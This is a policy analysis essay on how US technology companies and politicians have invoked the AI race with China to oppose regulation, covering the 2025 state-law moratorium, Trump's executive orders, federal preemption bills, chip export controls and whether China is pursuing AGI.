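*When the Chips are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, traces how the American technology industry has used the race with China since 2017. One author summarized it in Transformer, which another author edits. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a philanthropy active in AI safety. The summary draws on congressional testimony, advertisements, company papers and interviews. It presents what people said about China alongside the contracts, investments and government jobs that they or their associates obtained.

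The paper finds that the China race has been used to justify different policies over time. At first, companies used it to resist oversight and to sell AI to the military. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Under President Biden, officials who thought AGI might be near used the race to justify cutting China off from advanced chips. Under President Trump, it became a reason to remove rules and sell American technology abroad.

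The paper is persuasive about how flexible the argument is, but it is weaker evidence of the argument's influence. Its cases were chosen because people in them cited China, so they can't show how often those people got what they wanted, or how they fared compared with lobbyists who talked only about jobs. One of the cases is even evidence against that influence. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said R1 proved that Trump had been right to revoke the order. But Trump had promised during the campaign to do it on his first day, so Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision Trump had already made.

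Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied a smaller body of material more systematically. She analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, while Democrats controlled the Senate. She grouped passages by theme to find ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared. She found three: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it serve the nation's values and interests. She calls the last idea "AI nationalism".

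Her examples of AI nationalism are more varied than the usual talk of a race. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, warned senators against adopting China's rules, which he thought would harm the public. He used China as an example of too much regulation, while other companies complain that their Chinese competitors have too little. William Dally of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, wanted security concerns weighed against keeping America's lead. Some of the statements she classes as AI nationalism, such as Sam Altman's plea not to burden small companies, don't mention China.

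Leach argues that industry witnesses laid out these ideas and senators then took them up, but her material doesn't establish that order. The senator she quotes on China, Chris Coons, spoke at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM did testify at the first hearing, but the remarks she quotes from them are about protecting innovation and don't mention China. Coons may still have got the idea from companies, at that hearing or earlier. The paper is also inconsistent about how many people testified. Leach gives 21 when describing her method but later says that ten of sixteen came from industry, and her list has more than sixteen names. The list also classes Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as partly from industry, though both are academics who have called for stronger regulation. Her study does show that senators from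 the party more inclined to regulate were already talking about AI in these terms in 2023. She doesn't count how often China came up or follow any bill to see whether the talk changed it.

### The order Trump postponed in May 2026

On May 21, 2026, Trump called off the signing of an AI order and gave China as his reason, according to Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026), published that day. Because a president cited China himself, this is the best recent case for testing the influence of companies' China argument. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) explained that officials wanted the order's voluntary reviews of new models because they worried that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos, then unreleased, could help attackers break into computer networks.

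The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing ceremony only the day before. It canceled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. Nextgov heard that the reason was that other executives could not come, which is believable given the short notice. But Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that wealthy technology figures had lobbied Trump not to sign the order.

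The postponement followed lobbying, and Trump explained it by pointing to China. Showing that he got this reason from the lobbyists would require a record of what they told him about China. Without one, he could have taken it from them, or he could have had it already and needed only a push. The second is quite possible, since he has long talked about American dominance in AI.

The delay was also short. *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a CNBC reporter called the order Trump signed on June 2 a slightly weaker version of what people had expected. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes it as a sharp turn toward oversight. Both descriptions are fair, since the order was weaker than its drafts but stronger than anything the administration had done before. *Tech Companies Scramble to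 Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by the end of June, the administration's plans for vetting models had made some people in the industry miss Biden's approach. Whatever part China played in May, the government still moved toward more review of AI models.

### Whether the argument changes policy

The record clearly shows that companies have used China to argue against regulation for years, in public and in private notes, and at least once through paid former officials who did not disclose the payments. It is much less certain whether this argument changes what governments do.

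The China argument was probably not enough on its own to defeat the antitrust bills, which failed along with every other major technology competition bill in Congress in the four years before Fang wrote. The companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars opposing the bills and chose a message for each audience. They talked to Republicans about national security and jobs, and to reach Democrats they paid Black, Latino and LGBT organizations to argue that large platforms were good for their communities. The privacy bill of 2022 also failed, after a dispute over state laws and private lawsuits in which China was a minor point. Newsom gave a reason other than China for vetoing SB 1047.

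OpenAI's submission used China to argue for everything the company asked for. The White House's July 2025 plan included faster data center projects and more government buying of AI, but Transformer's description of it mentions no change to copyright. If that description is complete, this suggests that mentioning China was not enough to get a request granted, and that the administration took up the requests that already suited it.

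The best evidence of influence comes from legislators. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republicans would not support meaningful AI regulation, in order to keep America's technological dominance. He could block bills, but his party is skeptical of regulating most industries and might have blocked them anyway. A legislator who favors regulating other industries but gave up on regulating AI because of China would be more convincing evidence. Andreessen says he has seen such changes of mind, but he doesn't name anyone.

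The journalist Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor and one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China because it works. That is a sensible guess, since companies seldom spend $85 million on a message they think doesn't work. But the lobbyists could be wrong about what works, or could keep using the argument because it is easy to add to the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares them to earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats. Those groups had better access to information than the public and stood to gain from confrontational policies. AI companies have the same advantage when they tell officials how fast China is catching up, which makes it more likely that they influence policy but doesn't prove that they did in any particular case.

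The evidence suggests that the China argument makes it easier for politicians who already dislike a rule to reject it, and may persuade a few who are undecided. Evidence that it has defeated a rule that would otherwise have passed is hard to find. Critics have ample proof that companies use the race to argue against regulation, but those who say the race is the reason America lacks AI rules are going well beyond the evidence.

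### The split over chip exports

Some companies cite the race with China to ask for tighter rules on chip exports, so the race is not only a cover for deregulation. At a Washington conference, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD agreed that export controls should cover the most advanced chips, but she also wanted the world to build its AI on American technology. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan measured success by market share, which favors selling more. All three wanted the United States to win. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* concluded that the race had become an "all-purpose card" that could support almost any position.

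Each company's position fits its business. Nvidia, which calls the controls misguided, loses sales because of them. Anthropic does not sell chips, and the controls make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with it. Su's support for controls on the best chips comes close to being an exception. A legislator learns little about a policy from hearing that it is necessary to beat China, since another company is probably making the same argument against it.

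The export controls also weaken the broadest form of the claim that the China race is cover for deregulation. The government imposed them because it feared China, and they are among the costliest rules it has placed on the AI industry. Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who did much of the groundwork, came from government and research organizations, not chip companies, according to Transformer. Some had ties to groups that Coefficient Giving funded, so they were not free of outside influence, but they had no obvious financial reason to shut American firms out of a large market. Their work on the controls is stronger evidence of sincere belief than the private remarks of Biden's officials, because it came at the industry's expense.

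Other politicians believe in the AI race with China despite having little to gain from a particular company's success. According to Lawfare, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere. Politicians benefit from looking tough on China, and the AI industry's political spending gives some of them another reason to agree with the industry. But these incentives don't explain why people who want to regulate AI also believe in the race.

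In September 2026 Trump used the China argument against the companies. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down, and two days later he refused, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that he saw leadership in AI as part of the contest with China, and that he and his allies dismissed the executives' fears as overblown or self-serving. If Trump had invoked China only to please these executives, he would have had less reason to do so once they asked for a slowdown. He may have learned the argument from the industry years earlier, or from other technology investors who still oppose a slowdown. Later that month the White House announced an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with AI companies, and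 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

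## The fight over state AI laws since 2025

Since May 2025 Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. These attempts are the best test of the claim that the China race is cover for deregulation, because the companies wanted relief from the laws, the president himself warned about China, and the votes and texts are public. Supporters of overriding the laws also argued that fifty different sets of rules are costly to obey, which they usually called the patchwork problem. Congress could solve that problem with one strict national law, whereas the concern that rules help China catch up requires a light one.

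### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states and local governments for ten years from enforcing almost any rule on AI or "automated decision systems". The vote is poor evidence of support for that clause. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had voted for the bill without knowing about the clause, which she called "a pause for 10 years in federalism", according to MeriTalk.

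The bill was moving under a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass it by a simple majority, but only if every provision bears directly on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban so that states wanting a share of $500 million for AI would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) recounts that the change backfired because opponents warned that states could also lose their part of a $42 billion broadband program.

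Republican leaders cited China prominently in their case. *ICYMI*, a press release from Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the provision as a way to "beat China in the AI race". In June, Speaker Mike Johnson began an answer to reporters by worrying about "50 different states hyper-regulating AI", then said that heavy regulation by Democratic states could leave the country "in a compromised position against our enemies: China and others", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

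Business groups relied much more on complaints about a patchwork of state laws than on China. The committee's release quotes eleven supporters of the provision. Five complain of a patchwork and six mention American leadership or competitiveness, but only one, a startup group called the American Innovators Network, names China. On June 9 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than a hundred other business associations wrote to the Senate's leaders in support of the moratorium. Their letter discusses growth, small firms and the more than 1,000 AI bills that states and localities had introduced that year. It doesn't mention China, although the Chamber had cited the race in its lobbying on privacy law in 2022 and 2024. Perhaps the argument seemed out of place in a letter that local chambers of commerce and food equipment makers also signed.

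Late in June, Cruz made a deal with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican opponent. The deal cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including ones on child safety and a Tennessee act that protects singers from AI imitations of their voices. Advocacy groups attacked the new wording at once. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* reproduces a statement in which the Consumer Federation of America said the senators had made the provision worse for the public. Blackburn then backed out. According to Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she said the provision could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy before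 blocking the states.

Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell that struck the whole provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The count overstates how firm the opposition was, since Cruz himself voted to strike the provision after his deal collapsed. He thought the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Even an opponent of the moratorium, Jim Steyer of the children's group Common Sense Media, said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports both remarks.

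The moratorium came closer to passing than one would guess from the 99 to 1 vote, and one senator's change of mind was a major reason it failed. Her stated reasons concerned children, musicians and distrust of technology companies. Cruz did mention China when he withdrew the compromise, listing it with Governor Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader among those who "hated the moratorium". He left out the many Republicans who had opposed it. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders had led a majority of Republican governors in a letter against it.

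After the vote, supporters again differed on whether to mention China. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, said that the United States was in a race with countries that have national AI strategies and should not hold its companies back with conflicting state rules, StateScoop reported. Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association complained only of a "chaotic patchwork" that startups would have to navigate.

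The patchwork argument mattered more than the China argument in this first round, though neither was enough to save the provision. Supporters outside politics could make their whole case with the patchwork argument. Blackburn partly accepted it, since she was willing to let a federal law override state laws once the federal law protected people.

### The AI Action Plan and the December order

Three weeks later the administration tried a milder approach. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump's opening statement refers to "global competitors" and calls unchallenged technological dominance a national security imperative. The passage on state laws instead argues that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It says that federal AI money should not go to states with burdensome AI rules, but that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws"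 (quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*). The policy's effect would depend largely on who decided which laws were prudent.

Trump was blunter on November 18, when he asked Congress for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and suggested putting it in the annual defense bill. Otherwise, he warned, "China will easily catch us in the AI race", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). The China argument should have been most persuasive in a defense bill, but the text that lawmakers released on December 7 left preemption out, StateScoop reported.

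The next day Trump promised an executive order instead. Route Fifty's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws* (2025) reports that he wrote, "We are beating ALL COUNTRIES at this point in the race," but warned that state rules threatened the lead. American companies had built that lead while states were free to regulate them. Trump could still be right, since many of the state laws were new and more were coming, but his warning was a forecast that needed evidence.

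Trump signed the order on December 11. In the Oval Office, he said that "there's only going to be one winner" and that Chinese companies can go to one place for government approval, while American investors might need "50 different approvals", according to ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025). He also said China is unified because it has "one vote", President Xi Jinping's, according to NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025).

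In these remarks, Trump combines the two arguments by claiming that America will lose because its rules are scattered and China's are not. This is more specific than the usual warning because it includes a reason state laws would help China. But it supports having a single regulator and has no bearing on how strict that regulator should be. By Trump's own account, Chinese companies still need their government's approval.

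The White House's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the country is in a race "with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win, but it never names China. None of its three objections to state laws depends on a foreign rival. It says the laws form a patchwork that is especially hard on startups, increasingly make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and sometimes regulate business beyond the state's borders. Its example of bias is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which it says may force models to give false results.

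The race with China matters most to the order's call for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The patchwork of state laws is the order's main argument for overriding the states, but it doesn't justify light rules, because a demanding national law would end the patchwork just as well. The order's only general reason for keeping the rules light is that the United States has to win the race. The critics' complaint about deregulation applies mainly to that reasoning.

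An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one worked indirectly. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the most onerous laws, and states on the list would lose eligibility for part of the federal broadband money. Agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output. Finally, it called for a proposal to Congress that would not override lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or rules on the states' own use of AI.

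### The bills and lawsuits of 2026

The White House sent its proposal to Congress on March 20, 2026. On June 4, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Obernolte said the bill would help the United States "lead the world in AI", and Trahan began with the threats AI poses to national security and safety, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reported.

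The draft displeased people for opposite reasons. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

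On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose cosponsors included Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin. It would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. Its supporters again said they wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws and keep America "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI, which would cover most laws on hiring or lending.

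Over fourteen months, the main proposal in Congress shrank from a ten-year ban on enforcing nearly any AI law to a limit on three kinds of rules for developers. Its sponsors also began to offer federal duties in exchange, and they emphasized leadership and uniform rules more than fear of China. These changes are what one would expect from sponsors who needed Democratic votes, and they also suggest that the patchwork argument works better than the China argument when the two sides are bargaining.

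The administration meanwhile pressed its case through the agencies and courts. In April the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law, which relies on notices to the people affected, on May 14, before any court had ruled on the case. The Associated Press nonetheless reported in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court over a state AI law. On July 1 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

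Colorado's retreat is the best evidence that federal pressure worked, but the evidence isn't strong. The legislature had already postponed the original law in 2025, before either lawsuit or the executive order, so it was having doubts of its own. The Justice Department's case was about equal protection, so if its intervention did move Colorado, the threat of losing in court is more likely to be the reason than one official's remark about the AI race.

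By late November 2026 Congress had still not passed a law overriding state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The Democrats had won the House and would take control in January. On November 19 Trahan called for the FRONTIER Act to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. Trump's position on China had also shifted. KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* reported that in November he said he had agreed to "joint guardrails" with China, without explaining what they were. If both countries accepted common limits, it would be harder to argue that any American rule gives China an advantage.

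### Money and advertising

The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The December order also followed months of lobbying by AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order to Limit State-Level AI Regulations* (2025). The order gave the industry a weaker version of the moratorium the Senate had rejected.

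The Meta-funded American Edge Project was among the bluntest in making the China argument. After the Senate vote, its chief executive, Doug Kelly, predicted that red tape would bury American innovation and that China "will be the one that benefits".

Companies and investors then turned to elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted national AI rules to replace state ones. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a safety bill for the largest AI models. Meta set up its own super PACs, one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for races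 in other states. This spending suggests that Meta expected states to keep writing AI laws.

This money makes it harder to tell how much the China argument influences legislators. A legislator who drops a bill after hearing about China may instead be worried about an advertising campaign in the next primary, and is unlikely to admit it. The clearest cases are therefore those where legislators went ahead with a bill despite both the warnings and the money.

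### How the critics responded

The accountability critics fought the moratorium mainly with coalition letters. On May 19, 2025, more than 140 organizations, including Public Citizen, Mozilla, the American Federation of Teachers and a union of workers at Google's parent company, wrote to House leaders, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025). They argued that under the moratorium, even a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would be unaccountable to the public. Two days later, Common Sense Media (2025) announced a separate letter from 77 groups, including the youth organization Encode. State officials also wrote letters, including 40 attorneys general from both parties and more than 50 New York legislators, according to a roundup by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the large technology companies.

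The civil rights groups' letter is the most detailed. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) made it public on June 12. The Leadership Conference wrote it, and more than 50 other groups signed, including the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union, EPIC and several unions. They wanted the Senate to remove the ban entirely because it "cannot be saved through edits". They warned that states might lose the power to enforce existing laws, such as those in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require tests of face recognition software. Six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by such software were Black, according to the letter. The groups also feared for older civil rights and consumer laws, since the term "automated decision systems" could mean almost any computerized system.

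The letter does not mention China. Its closest response to the China argument is a remark that innovation and fairness can go together. It does reject the idea that AI needs time to grow, saying that AI is "no longer a nascent industry" because companies are making billions from it. EPIC signed both this letter and the May letter, but the May letter, as EPIC quoted it, called AI "this nascent industry" when warning of its unpredictable risks.

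When Trump tried to use the defense bill to ban state AI laws in November, more than 250 organizations objected, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Friends of the Earth. In Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), the group's policy director said the only people who wanted the ban were technology executives and "the allies they bought". This accusation of bad motives was unfair to the small businesses and free-market groups that supported preemption. The announcement does not discuss whether state laws would help China.

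EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued after the December order that a president cannot eliminate state laws. EPIC told the FTC in July that the agency could not preempt state law either, and complained that Colorado's new act dropped important safety and testing requirements. If Butler is right, the order is legally weak no matter how dangerous China is. But his argument does not help Congress decide whether to override state laws, which it has the power to do.

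The critics mostly ignored the China argument in this fight and talked about children, discrimination, fraud and corporate power. That was probably wise, because their most useful allies were Republican governors and senators, many of whom consider China a serious threat and would not have signed a letter that called the race a pretext. When Senator Cantwell celebrated the vote, she said that Congress could now work on rules that speed up American leadership in AI and still protect consumers, which accepts the goal of leading. But the letters offered little to reassure a legislator who was sincerely worried about China. Food & Water Watch did confront the race argument in its July 2026 article, a year after the Senate vote.

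Mitt Romney, the former Republican senator from Utah, made one of the sharpest replies in November 2026. He complained that the country had rushed AI without safeguards in order to stay ahead of China, while selling China the chips it needed to get ahead. His charge of inconsistency can persuade even people who think the race is real, and it comes closer to evidence of bad faith than most of what the critics collected. The charge is still incomplete, because some officials who favor chip sales believe the sales keep China dependent on American technology.

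### The case for one national standard

The proponents' best argument is about interstate commerce, not China. A company that sells software across the country can't easily build a separate version for each state, so it tends to follow the strictest rule everywhere. The Chamber points out in its letter that people in states that chose not to regulate would then get the restricted product too. In effect, legislators in one large state would make policy for people in other states who can't vote them out. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly to deal with problems like this.

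Thierer warned the House committee about differing definitions, paperwork and threats of liability, which a large company can hand to its lawyers but a startup often can't. He said the consequences would include slower growth, worse health, lost opportunities to learn and, last on his list, weaker national security. Elsewhere he predicted that fifty sets of rules would "crush" American firms, according to R Street Institute's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation*. If he is right, state laws meant to restrain the biggest companies could protect them from competition, which should particularly worry the critics.

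Some of the numbers behind this case are weak. The figure of a thousand counts bills, not laws. *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, an article in the pro-free-market magazine Reason, put the number of state AI laws that would stay in force at nearly 100. The Chamber also cited a survey in which a quarter of small business owners were avoiding AI tools over "legal or compliance issues", but those issues could include copyright or customers' privacy as well as state AI laws.

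The case is most convincing for rules about how developers build and test the largest models, because a company trains such a model once and sells it everywhere. It is weaker for rules about how a landlord or an employer uses AI, since businesses already deal with housing and employment laws that differ by state. The FRONTIER Act makes roughly this distinction. The moratorium did not, and it would have removed state rules for ten years without replacing them with a national standard. The Chamber answered that a pause would give Congress time to write one. States had reason to doubt this, given how long Congress has failed to pass a general privacy law.

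### What the states did

By mid-June 2026, states had neither stopped nor slowed their AI legislation, even though President Trump had adopted the China argument. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and that some of the sponsors were Republicans. Illinois legislators had voted almost unanimously for a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to have plans for preventing a catastrophe and to let an independent auditor check whether they follow them. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threat, saying that Illinois is "pretty independent". The vote is strong evidence that the China argument is not decisive, because these models matter most to a rivalry with China and Republican legislators still voted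 to regulate them six months after Trump's order.

Voters did not seem to want less regulation either. Tom Perriello, a Democrat running for Congress, had planned to avoid discussing AI in the first months of his campaign, but people asked him about it at every event in his first week. *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (Perriello, 2026) compares preemption to the 1990s trade agreement that many workers blame for lost factory jobs. A candidate's account of his own audiences is weak evidence, though it is consistent with the broad coalitions against the moratorium.

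States retreated on some subjects. Governors vetoed or otherwise blocked several broad bills that they thought would be too hard on the industry, including some that would have held developers responsible for biased systems, and legislators came back with narrower ones. Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination. States weakened their rules on bias, which have the least to do with China, while adding rules on the most powerful models, where the China argument is strongest. Fear of losing the race would more likely have produced the opposite pattern. Lobbying, the cost to business and the political fight over discrimination law are better explanations.

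State legislatures can't decide what Congress does about AI, however. Supporters of preemption needed Congress to pass a new law overriding the states, and they failed to win the votes. Opponents of strong federal rules only need enough members to withhold support, so the China argument may be more useful for blocking those rules than for overriding state laws. By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed neither a preemption law nor strong rules of its own.

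## Whether China is running the same race

The China race argument assumes that China wants the lead in AI and is close enough to take it. Americans use "race" for at least four contests: building AGI first, gaining a military advantage, winning customers, and deciding whose civilization will prevail. China could take part in one and ignore another, so whether the assumption is true depends on which contest the argument is about.

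### AGI

If China's government were racing to AGI, it would probably make AGI a national target, spend as heavily as American companies do, and concentrate scarce chips among a few organizations. Chinese companies could also race on their own without the government taking part.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* makes the same point by arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win.

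In an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke expected the United States and China to keep competing in AI, as they do in other fields. But they saw a race to AGI only among American companies, which were using the specter of Chinese AGI to justify it. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea that China is in this race a dangerous fiction, partly because it could come true. If Chinese leaders decide that the United States is seeking lasting dominance, they will have a reason to start racing.

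China's published plans mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the government's main AI strategy, focuses on using AI across industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. One of his co-authors wrote that account, but *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the strategy similarly, with a goal of integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and has a full chapter on computing power. On AGI, it promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a widely useful tool more than a machine that rivals people.

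A secret project would not appear in a published plan, so what the government does with chips is better evidence. A serious state-led attempt at AGI would need to centralize computing power, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. Osaji (2026) points out in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that the Five-Year Plan does centralize control over where data centers go, but explains this as a way to make training cheaper. Choosing the sites doesn't give the government control over what the chips compute, though it could make the chips easier to pool later.

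*The three main doctrines* also cites the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment and a report that China told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. Both could be part of a race to AGI, but ordinary industrial policy would explain the investment just as well, and fear of espionage would explain the travel advice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* finds nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Two of its three authors had already expressed doubt in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race to AGI was under way, although they take the danger of AI catastrophe seriously.

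The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. This used to be easy to discount because their companies' budgets were small. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), for which Thompson interviewed a dozen experts, reports that the belief that China has little interest in AGI is weakening. A leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot, another leading developer, has the same goal. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms are so committed to AGI, and he describes them as fast followers that expect to borrow American work on safety and security.

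Many Chinese researchers also expect AGI to grow slowly out of robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. The Chinese view may partly reflect the fact that China has many robots and too few advanced chips. But the difference is shrinking. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

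Officials have begun to talk about superintelligence too. In January 2026 the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published Peng and Zeng's *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (2026), a conversation between one of its commentators and a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects" the new term and "attaches importance" to Trump's use of it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

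In mid-November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and it may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

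As of late 2026, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but the government has not visibly made it a national project. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument fits the government better than the companies, and it was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. Officials who believe an intelligence explosion is possible have more reason both to fear one and to want to get there first.

### Military advantage

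An army can use AI systems much narrower than AGI to steer drones, pick targets or break into networks, so the United States could still have reason to worry about China even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about AGI. China is in this military contest if its armed forces are planning for such systems and acquiring them.

China plans openly for military AI. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council called for civilian and military developers to share their work, and in a 2019 defense white paper, the government wrote that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. China also has the factories for it. VandeHei notes that one Chinese company, DJI, has more than 70 percent of the world drone market, and that more than half of the industrial robots installed in 2024 went to China.

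How much China's leading AI developers help the military is less clear. Paul Triolo wrote in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that the companies building China's most advanced models were all civilian and had little or no link to the military. In June 2025, an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was aiding China's military and intelligence services. Outsiders can't easily check either statement. Whether the companies have such ties may matter less than it seems, because they publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and the Chinese military can use those models without a contract.

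The United States is doing the same things. *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, by the Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026), cites foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which suggests that both sides had military AI in mind.

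This rivalry is real, but "race" is a poor word for it. As an article in Lawfare argues, military AI capabilities keep accumulating, with no finish line. A country six months behind is at a disadvantage but hasn't lost.

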